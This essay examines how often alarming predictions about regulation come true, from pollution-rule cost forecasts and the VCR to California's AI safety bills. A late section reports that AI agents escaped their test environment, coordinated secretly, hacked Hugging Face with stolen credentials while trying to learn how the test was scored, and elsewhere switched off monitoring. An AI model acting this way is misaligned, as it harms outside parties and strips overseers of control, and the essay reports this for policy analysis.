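A critic speaking to allies may think exaggeration works much better than it does. PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment in which participants rated good and bad arguments on eight political topics. They could tell good arguments from bad, but agreeing with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. A weak objection to drone registration will sound better to people who dislike registration, so their approval is poor evidence that it would convince anyone else.

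Anderson and colleagues, who found conservatives somewhat readier than liberals to accept slippery slope arguments, also looked at what people say to their own side. They collected about 57,000 posts and comments from two liberal and two conservative political forums on Reddit and had ChatGPT rate how much each relied on slippery slope thinking, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a lot). The conservative forums averaged 0.47 and the liberal ones 0.40, a very small difference. On average, each extra point went with about 2.8 more upvotes (other users' marks of approval), and this association held after adjusting for comment length and the forum's politics.

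This is only weak evidence that exaggeration is rewarded, because users of a partisan forum are mostly voting on comments from their own side. An upvote doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind, and people who distrusted the comment may have scrolled past. The ratings were also rough, since ChatGPT and two of the researchers gave the same score to only about two thirds of the 391 comments that both had rated. A comment can also rely on slippery slope thinking without exaggerating, as Volokh's better examples do.

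The rest of their 15 studies mostly used everyday arguments, such as that eating a cookie tonight leads to regaining 15 pounds. The correlation between conservatism and accepting these arguments averaged 0.24. People with more extreme politics in either direction did not rate them consistently higher or lower than moderates did. So the same exaggerated chain of consequences may damage a critic's credibility less with one audience than with another, even when the topic isn't political.

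Two of these studies suggest that an implausible chain is more convincing when it includes the intermediate steps. In one, 500 people rated either a full chain or a version that skipped to the end. One full chain said that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he'll spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke, while the short version left out the $20. People found the full chain more logical, although it requires more things to happen. Similarly, the forecasters gave a higher probability to a break in US-Soviet relations when the story included an invasion of Poland. "Registration means a police state" may therefore sound sillier than a longer story with the same ending, even if the longer story is no better supported.

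In the other study, Anderson and colleagues asked half of 501 participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before rating each argument. These participants gave an average rating of 4.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.5 for everyone else. Together with the straw man experiments, this suggests that exaggeration works best on people who have little time or reason to think. Committee members who will have to defend their votes should be harder to fool than people reading a forum, though none of these studies tested legislators.

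### Frightening messages

Research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act on it, suggests that alarm does not regularly turn people away. A warning that smoking causes cancer is one example of a fear appeal. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants, in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Fear appeals changed people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they described the danger as severe and when they told people what they could do about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

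This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening people is self-defeating. But many of the messages were about real, well-documented health risks, and a message can be frightening without being exaggerated. The analysis also measured whether people took the advice, not whether they kept trusting the adviser. A critic of a drone ban can conclude that describing how bad it would be for hobbyists is unlikely to hurt their case, particularly if they also suggest an amendment. The analysis doesn't show that they can safely exaggerate, for example by falsely claiming that the ban would lead to a police state.

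Some researchers make a different complaint about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. They say that such warnings, exaggerated or not, draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and the spread of false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. People were generally much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

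The two worries don't seem to compete for ordinary readers, at least right after they read a headline. They might still compete for legislators' time or newspaper space, which the experiments didn't examine. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask whether readers thought less of the people who gave the warnings, so their result doesn't settle whether predicting catastrophe damages a critic's credibility.

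### After the prediction fails

The story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers stop listening after several false alarms, is a familiar warning about exaggeration. In 2021, David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them had passed without the catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck worry that such failures make the public less willing to believe climate scientists, including those who never made such predictions.

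Their collection shows that the false alarms happened, but not that they reduced anyone's trust. Showing that would require measuring what the same people thought of the forecasters before and after the date passed. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be around to see it succeed. Survivors would therefore see a long run of failures whether or not the danger had been real. This is a fair defense of people who warn of human extinction, but it doesn't help those who predict smaller disasters, such as a police state, that would leave plenty of witnesses.

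A failed prediction should reduce trust in a critic only slightly if the critic gave it a low probability, and much more if the critic called it certain. Stating a probability makes a warning less dramatic, but it protects the critic's credibility if the prediction fails, provided listeners remember the probability as well as the warning.

The German experiments on stretched arguments leave open whether the politician's loss of support would last. If it fades, a stretched argument does a politician little lasting harm. But people may forget who made a claim and still think less of politicians in general, in which case much of the harm falls on other speakers. For example, a hobbyist who predicted a police state might not suffer at all, while an engineer who later warns, with good evidence, that the register's database is easy to hack finds that the committee has stopped listening to complaints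 about the register.

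## How earlier predictions about technology rules turned out

For most kinds of harm, nobody has counted how often alarming forecasts come true. The main exception is cost. US agencies have to estimate what a major rule will cost before they adopt it, and economists sometimes check the actual cost later. Most of the rules they have studied limit pollution or protect workers, often by making an industry change its equipment or chemicals.

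### Predicted and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' cost estimates with later figures for 28 US and foreign rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. In a longer 1999 version covering 25 rules, Harrington and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the later figure.

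This record covers regulators' forecasts, not critics', so it is not by itself a reason to discount any warning about cost. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's forecasts because firms have a motive to exaggerate. Those forecasts were probably further off than the regulators'. In 1980 a consulting firm found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tended to overestimate what industries would spend on pollution equipment, and that the industries' own overestimates were somewhat larger, though Harrington and colleagues think the firm's data were too rough to rely on.

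A rule can also cost less than predicted because it achieved less than planned. Regulators at the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. Their totals were wrong mainly because they misjudged how much pollution the rules would remove. When OSHA limited fumes from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, firms spent far less than it had predicted, largely because many did not fully comply. When it limited lead, employers mostly handed out protective gear instead of cleaning the air. A critic who had said that these rules would be expensive to carry out properly could still have been right, because firms did not carry them out that way.

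Harrington and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the assessment of a prediction depends on what one counts. In it, regulators predict that a rule will cover 100 plants, but it covers 200 cleaner ones.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant before the rule | 100 units | 50 units |
| Daily emissions per plant after the rule | 25 units | 25 units |
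| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per daily unit removed | $2,667 | $4,000 |

Compared with the prediction, the rule cost half as much per plant, exactly the same in total, and 50 percent more per unit of pollution removed, so both sides of a later dispute could cite it truthfully.

When the cost per unit did turn out low, it was usually because people had found a cheaper way to comply. In the early 1970s, officials were setting a limit on residues of hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. They estimated that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals, assuming that farmers would carry on as before. After officials adopted the limit, farmers took steps to protect their herds, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

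Regulators have reasons to leave cheaper ways of complying out of their estimates. The law often requires them to show that a standard is achievable, so they name an existing technology and estimate its cost, even though firms may use something cheaper. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected, because firms complain when an estimate is too low but hardly anyone has a reason to complain when it is too high.

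Later research casts doubt on the idea that the errors are nearly always in the same direction. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not tell whether the agency's estimates were generally too high or too low. Their clearest finding was that firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules differently from how the EPA had expected. For example, the agency thought most car factories would capture paint fumes with expensive equipment, but manufacturers mostly changed the paint, often at all their factories at once.

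Another difficulty is that the rules in these studies are not a representative sample. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny share of regulation. They produce public price data, and economists like to study them. Regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. Harrington and colleagues also consulted more than 50 experts. Some were sure that detailed evidence existed about particular rules, but for several of those rules the researchers could not find any.

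Morgan and Pasurka (2023), in *Ex Ante Costs Versus Ex Post Costs of the Large Municipal Waste Combustor Rule*, avoided the problem of choosing a famous mistake by studying a rule that the EPA had picked at random from 42 major ones. The study covers only this one rule, which limited pollution from plants that burn household waste. Equipment to control nitrogen oxides typically cost less than the agency had estimated, mercury controls tended to cost more, and controls for soot and sulfur dioxide cost about as much as estimated.

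### The acid rain program

The most frequently cited forecast concerns acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited the sulfur dioxide that coal-burning power plants could emit and created tradable permits, called allowances, each good for one ton. In 1997 the head of the EPA, Carol Browner, testified that industry had predicted a price of about $1,500 per allowance, and that allowances were selling for less than $100. She was defending new air quality standards, so the story served as an argument that industry's warnings about them were exaggerated too.

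Smith, Platt and Ellerman called such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998). According to Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998), which published their article, initial estimates were $225 to $500 a ton for the program in full operation, and lower for the earlier years, when Browner was speaking. Some industry estimates were much higher, but $1,500 was the highest.

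The price of an allowance also differs from the cost of the program, because it reflects the cost of removing one more ton after plants have already paid for their equipment. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* traces the low price partly to mistaken expectations and investments that firms could not reverse. Utilities that expected expensive allowances installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. They then needed fewer allowances, so the price fell. Studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed put the program's yearly cost in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million, compared with the EPA's prediction of $700 million to $1.5 billion.

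Over a longer period the program did cost much less than expected. Scrubbers removed about 95 percent of the sulfur instead of the predicted 80 to 85 percent. But Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute much of the savings to laws unrelated to pollution. In 1976 and 1980 Congress let railroads set their own rates, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the East. Railroad deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons a year without the program. The forecasters left these reductions out of their baseline, so they counted the cost of achieving them as a cost of the program.

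Supporters of the 1990 U.S. acid rain program also misjudged its effects, though voting for it was a very good decision. They wanted to save lakes and forests, which have recovered much more slowly than they hoped. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates that the program brought benefits worth $59 billion to $116 billion a year, at a cost of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of those benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles. Hardly anyone had considered this effect in 1990, when some studies projected that benefits and costs would be about equal.

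### "We just do not have the technology"

*Industry Claims about the Costs of the Clean Air Act* (2009), a fact sheet from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, collects several other predictions that industry made about the same 1990 law. Ford testified in 1989 that "we just do not have the technology to comply" with new limits on exhaust fumes, but in 1993 carmakers began producing cars that met them. In January 1990 a trade association for makers of air conditioners and refrigerators opposed a plan to end production of CFCs, coolants that damage the ozone layer, by July 1996. The association predicted that supermarket refrigerators and hospital cooling systems would shut down. The government set an earlier deadline, the end of 1995, and the shutdowns did not happen.

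These two warnings were fairly tested, because the rules took effect and the CFC deadline was even earlier than the one industry had feared. Ford may have been telling the truth about 1989. The weak step was assuming that technology unavailable on the day of the hearing would still be unavailable on the day of the deadline.

The fact sheet is less convincing as a survey of industry's record, because the committee listed only warnings that had failed and published it while the House was considering a climate bill. The fact sheet compared industry's forecast of $51 billion to $91 billion a year with the EPA's estimate of $31 billion for the following year. It also reported that electricity prices fell in most states after 1990, although utilities had predicted increases of 10 percent or more in some of them. But prices could have fallen for other reasons and still been higher than they would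 have been without the law.

Critics who say that a technology won't be ready are sometimes right. In 2010 the EPA issued a rule requiring more renewable fuel. It expected large volumes of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, and it estimated that the rule would save money, based on a forecast that gasoline would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. Fraas and colleagues report that producers never made this ethanol on a commercial scale and that the agency had to lower some of its targets. They also report that the two prices stayed close together, so the agency probably underestimated the rule's cost.

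It's hard to see how a legislator could have told these cases apart in advance. The paint that car factories adopted was still under development when the EPA wrote its rule, and so was a successful method of filtering arsenic from drinking water. Grass-based ethanol was under development too. A critic can usefully ask what happens if the technology is late, because a target that regulators can lower does less damage than a fixed one.

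In its 1992 rule on testing car exhausts, the EPA planned for tests on 56 million vehicles, but only four states had started them by 1999. The agency had underestimated what repairs would cost and greatly overestimated how much pollution they would prevent.

Governments usually underestimate the cost of things they build themselves. Harrington and colleagues describe how Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, routinely gave legislators low estimates and asked for more money once construction was under way. In eight US cities, local officials greatly overestimated how many people would ride new rail lines and underestimated the cost of building them. People who want a project have a reason to estimate its cost low, while people who have to pay for a rule have a reason to estimate high. A drone register requires both a state database and paperwork for hobbyists, so legislators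 should probably expect the database to cost more than the sponsors say and the paperwork to bother hobbyists less than the critics say.

### Hollywood and the video recorder

On April 12, 1982, Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified before a House subcommittee about the video recorder. He said it was to film producers what the Boston strangler was to a woman home alone. Schoen, in *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*, also quotes him calling the recorder a "tidal wave" that would make the industry "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage". By 1986, according to Film Fetish's *The VCR is to the American film producer and the American public*, consumers were spending $4.4 billion a year buying and renting tapes and $3.8 billion at movie theaters.

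Valenti was supporting a bill to put a charge on recorders and blank tapes and give the money to the film and television industries, as Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) explains. People often remember him instead as the man who tried to ban the recorder, and Schoen introduces the testimony that way. The Congressional Research Service (1985) described a general consensus that nobody wanted to forbid home taping, and a dispute only about whether copyright owners should be paid for it. Valenti was therefore predicting what would happen if Congress let people tape for free. Congress never imposed the charge, so his prediction is a better test than most.

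Valenti was right that people would tape films from television, but wrong to conclude that the industry would lose money overall, because studios could sell tapes to play on the same machines. Applying Hansson's test of alternative effects in 1982 might have revealed this mistake.

The spending figures come from a weak source, and they overstate what studios earned, since video shops kept part of the rental money. Valenti could also say that the studios would have earned even more with the charge. That may be true, but a smaller gain is not the hemorrhage he predicted. In 1986 he warned the Senate about a narrower problem, people using two recorders to copy rented or purchased cassettes. *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that he called this "a deadly virus" and wanted manufacturers to install a device costing less than 15 cents to stop it. This claim was more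 credible than the one about the strangler, because each copy could replace a sale.

### Hackers in Nebraska

In 2017 Nebraska's legislature considered a "right to repair" bill, which would have required electronics companies to supply independent repairers with parts, manuals and diagnostic tools. Its sponsor, Senator Lydia Brasch, said that an Apple lobbyist warned her that Nebraska would be the only state with such a law and would become "the mecca for bad actors". Vice's *Apple Tells Lawmaker that Right to Repair iPhones Will Turn Nebraska Into* reported her account, and Reisinger (2017) repeated it in *Fortune*. Both articles rely on Brasch, who opposed Apple on the bill and is the only source for the warning. Apple did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

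According to Brasch, the lobbyist argued that repair tools would help hackers and that hackers would move to Nebraska to get them. The first claim is plausible, because the bill covered software for getting around locks that prevent repairs. The second is hard to believe, since people can send manuals and software across state lines. Brasch would have had much less to ridicule if the lobbyist had made only the first claim.

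The bill did not pass, so nobody could observe its effects. The nearest evidence comes from Massachusetts, which passed a law on car repairs in 2012. Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair company iFixit, told Vice that the law had the same wording and had not caused car thefts or attracted hackers. He has a commercial interest in the answer, and a phone holds more private information than most cars did in 2012, but he was citing a law that had been tried. Brasch also said that the lobbyists offered to drop their opposition if she took phones out of the bill. A company would make that offer whether it was protecting its repair business or sincerely thought phones were the dangerous part.

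### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning may fail to come true because people listened to it. Harrington and colleagues describe a common sequence in which an industry says that a proposed rule will cause bankruptcies, and the government postpones it. When the rule takes effect, it costs much less than the industry predicted, and people cite the prediction as another of industry's "wolf sightings". But if the government had adopted the rule at once, the cost might have been close to the prediction.

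Delay can give companies time to develop substitutes, as it did with CFCs. In 1986 nobody had a commercial method of producing HFC-134a, a substitute coolant. Companies worked intensively on alternatives during the two years the EPA spent developing its rule, and from 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used HFC-134a. But delay doesn't always help. States started the new exhaust tests years late, and the repairs still cost more than the EPA had predicted.

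Objections can also change the rule itself. A 1997 study of twelve rules found that regulators had made cost-saving changes to all of them during drafting. Agencies do not always update their estimates afterward, so a forecast may describe a stricter rule than the one that took effect. When the EPA banned the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986, it predicted that peanut farmers would lose about $70 million in the first year. It then granted emergency exemptions that let them use another weedkiller, paraquat, and they instead saved about $400,000 a year, though paraquat does environmental damage of its own. The cost of the ban without the exemptions is unknown.

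When a predicted harm never arrives, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it. The difference lies in what they did after the warning. Congress did not impose the charge Valenti wanted, and the film industry prospered anyway, so his prediction failed. But if a critic predicts a drone ban, the legislature responds by making the register expire after five years, and no ban follows, the sponsors can't fairly call the critic an alarmist, because the bill the critic warned about never passed. The critic can't claim to have prevented a ban either, since there might never have been one.

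Critics can make their forecasts easier to check by stating the conditions, for example that a ban is likely within ten years if the register has no expiry date. If a neighboring state then passes the same bill without an expiry date, people can see whether a ban follows there.

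## Predicted consequences in the dispute over regulating artificial intelligence

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made California the first US state to regulate the most advanced AI systems in order to prevent catastrophes. Opponents argued against it mainly by predicting its consequences. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Because the bill never became law, its effects can't be observed, but several of the predictions began with claims about what it required, which can be checked against its text.

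The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to models adapted from these for over $10 million. Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or something comparable. They also had to write a safety plan and publish it with secrets removed, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

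### Four predictions and the text

Opponents of California's AI safety bill predicted that developers would have to prove every use of a model safe, that they would go to jail for honest mistakes, that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, and that startups would have to comply. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) assesses all four predictions. The bill changed several times, so a prediction that was fair about one draft could be false about the next.

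| Prediction | Rule in the June 5 draft | Rule in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove every use safe | "Reasonable assurance" that the model lacks catastrophic capabilities | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe |
| Honest mistakes mean jail | Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Yearly statement, with civil penalties only |
| The shutdown rule kills open-source AI | Developers must be able to stop copies in their custody, control or possession | Developers must be able to stop models they control |
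| Startups must comply | Duties begin at $100 million in training costs | The same, or $10 million for adapting a covered model |

The first prediction was already false when a group of Caltech researchers made it in an open letter, because the California Legislature had written into the bill that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The prediction had been closer to the truth in the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed a draft that referred to developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That standard is hard to meet because nobody can test a model for everything. Even that draft concerned catastrophic capabilities, not every use. The opponents were right on one point, that developers had to allow for what outside experts could make a model do by modifying it. Brookings argues that developers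 already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the final bill would mostly have spelled out an existing duty.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the false claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false, so a prosecutor would have had to prove a deliberate lie. A developer who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith could also comply with the June draft by promptly reporting the error and switching the model off until it met the other requirements. Some people had a more reasonable worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the threat of a charge to pressure developers. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August.

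It was unclear whether the shutdown rule threatened open-source AI. Developers of open-source models let anyone download and change them, and can't switch off the copies afterward. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the rule would make it impossible to publish models this way. A June 20 amendment applied the rule to copies of a model, modified or not, only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Li came out against the bill after this amendment, so she had some basis for her reading, although earlier drafts had plainly required control. The final text removed the ambiguity.

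Li also objected, more narrowly, that people would hesitate to build products on a model that its maker might shut down (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). This objection ignores the baseline, because a company that rents out access to a model can already switch it off whenever it likes. Supporters of open models had a better argument, based on the reasonable care rule. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have found it careless to publish a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove, and some companies would have stopped publishing their most powerful models.

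The claim that startups had to comply with the bill was false from June onward. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill covered anyone who adapted a model, whatever the cost. The June draft did define "developer" broadly, as anyone who creates, owns or is responsible for a model, but the duties applied only to developers with very expensive models. Earlier drafts had set the threshold by computing power or performance, with no dollar amount. A critic was right to say in April that smaller companies would eventually cross that threshold, because computing gets cheaper every year.

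Brookings thinks the first misreading helped persuade legislators to drop "reasonable assurance", which probably weakened the bill. So a false prediction may have changed the bill even though anyone could have refuted it by reading a few pages. In experiments too, speakers who misrepresent the other side lose some trust but little persuasive power. Opponents had told the public that the bill covered too many developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it regulated only the largest models. He wrote in his veto message that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

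### The objections that did not depend on a misreading

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation by regulating the development of AI models, and that a law should regulate harmful uses instead. OpenAI added that the dangers in the bill, such as biological weapons, were matters of national security that the federal government should handle. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to "premature requirements based on [the] underdeveloped science" of AI safety. She also thought the bill dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and faked sexual images.

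OpenAI's argument depended on what a state law was being compared with. A state law would add little if Congress was about to act, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his. But Congress had still not passed one by December 2026, so the better comparison was between a state law and no law specifically about catastrophic risk.

Lofgren's argument about the science was probably the strongest. If nobody knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, companies may spend heavily on tests that miss the danger, and the public may trust the results. Brookings agrees that researchers were still working out how to find everything a model can do. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, answered that the bill let developers design their own tests, and called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". His point about test design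 answers the complaint that the law would lock in bad methods, but it doesn't show that the tests would work. The way to find out would be to compare companies' test results with what their models later did.

Supporters of California's SB 1047 also made predictions. Anthropic, an AI company that the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support and predicted a potential for serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, a supporter, called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get." California enacted a lighter law within about a year.

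### The narrower laws

That law was Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the main duties it imposes. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on its capabilities and their risk assessments. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

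New York followed. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The version that became law instead matches California's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, adding independent audits and stronger protection for employees who report problems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

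Some people who usually oppose regulation have accepted this approach. In October, John Bailey compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the law works because its scope is limited.

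The first results don't support the prediction that such laws stifle innovation, though a year is a short time in which to test it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) observes that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after SB 53 passed. This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have required more, and no one can observe the advances that companies would have made without SB 53. The prediction would gain support if companies delayed releases and named the law as the reason, or if research moved to states without such a law.

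Other critics predicted that SB 53 would achieve nothing, an example of Hirschman's futility thesis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that a company could obey the law by publishing a plan to do essentially nothing, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new plan. The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that published promises don't bind anyone in practice. A first test came in September 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. Without the law, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking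 its word. Whether the promises are binding depends on what the state does about such complaints.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lofgren called the dangers SB 1047 addressed hypothetical, and many people regarded the idea of AI systems escaping from a laboratory as science fiction. In July 2026, part of that scenario happened. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, could hack. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and discovered a previously unknown security flaw. California alleges in its complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's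 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR, the evaluation organization, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

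The incident is good evidence for several early links in the argument that people could lose control of AI. Agents left the environment their developers had built to contain them, cooperated with one another, and attacked an outside company without being told to. It wasn't isolated. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. According to Boone, OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

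The later steps in the argument have much less support. The agents had a narrow goal, and METR's account gives no reason to think they were trying to gain lasting power. According to Hugging Face, they reached five customer datasets, which is far short of the $500 million in damage that SB 1047 counted as a critical harm. People still controlled OpenAI's computers afterward. Someone who gave a 5 percent chance to human extinction from AI should raise it somewhat, because an event the argument led people to expect has occurred. Someone who thought AI escaped only in fiction has to change their mind. The next evidence to look for is whether agents in later incidents try to keep themselves running, acquire resources they don't need for the task, or resist people who try to stop them.

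Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. It's less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. If the bill had covered models of this size, OpenAI would have had to protect them against misuse, be able to shut them down, and report within 72 hours any incident in which a model acting on its own increased the risk of critical harm. But the bill's duty to install safeguards before using a model did not apply to evaluations, and these agents were in an evaluation. The state might have heard about the problem sooner, which is a smaller benefit than supporters might claim.

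The attack also tested the view that existing law is enough. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, critics of AI-specific laws can argue with some justification that existing laws work, although a suit comes after the harm. If the court finds that those laws don't cover such conduct, the case for an AI-specific law becomes stronger.

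### Whether one law leads to a stricter one

Some opponents accept that transparency rules do little harm but object that they could lead to stricter ones. They argue that a company that has to publish a safety plan now may later need a license. Events since 2025 give this forecast some support. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, and Illinois added audits, which advocates had failed to get into either earlier law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the break-in.

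The effect of the earlier laws is hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. OpenAI changed its position because of the attack, which would have produced demands for tougher rules even if California had passed nothing. But the Illinois legislature passed its audit rule before the attack became public, so the example of the earlier laws probably did contribute there. Rules have also not always become tougher, since New York's final law was milder than the bill its legislature first passed.

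*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, offers material for answering the slope objection. They distinguish rules about what companies may build from rules that require companies to document and report what they are doing. Governments need good evidence before imposing the first kind, but if they also wait for it before imposing the second, they may never get it, because the companies hold most of it. They note that tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. On this view, a reporting rule gives later legislators better grounds for deciding whether a license is needed, without committing them to one.

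This is a good answer to critics who think the rules will become stricter for no reason. It is weaker against Volokh's version of the argument, because a reporting rule, like the drone register, creates lists, contacts and an experienced office, all of which make stricter regulation cheaper. Ziosi and colleagues describe informing future policy as one of SB 53's purposes. A critic can therefore expect further rules, but has to show that legislators would adopt them even if the reports revealed little danger. The best test would be a period with few serious incidents. If legislators then loosened the rules or let them lapse, the fear that rules only get stricter would look exaggerated.

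### A patchwork of state laws

The most common prediction since 2025 has been that fifty states will pass fifty different AI laws, and that the cost of following them all will stifle innovation. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that many states might import European-style regulation, with profound consequences for economic growth, small businesses and national security. The White House used the same argument for a federal standard that would override the states' laws. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two earlier attempts to override state laws had failed in Congress.

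The weakest step is the inference from many laws to conflicting laws. A company that publishes one safety plan and sends it to three states pays little extra. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

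The prediction was more reasonable when people first made it. The Reason Foundation pointed out that New York's bill covered some models that cost as little as $5 million, while a Michigan bill counted only spending, not computing power. It warned that five or ten more definitions would be hard to comply with. New York then aligned its law with California's, perhaps partly because of such warnings. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows developments through June 2026, still finds that states and countries disagree about definitions and scope. These differences can matter a great deal to a company that falls under one definition but not another.

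The argument is also stronger for AI laws other than the three on advanced models. Colorado has a law against discrimination by automated systems, Utah requires some chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and such rules apply to far more businesses. Critics who cite the total number of state AI bills mix the two groups together. Many of the businesses covered by these broader rules already deal with different privacy laws in more than a dozen states, and the baseline should include those laws.

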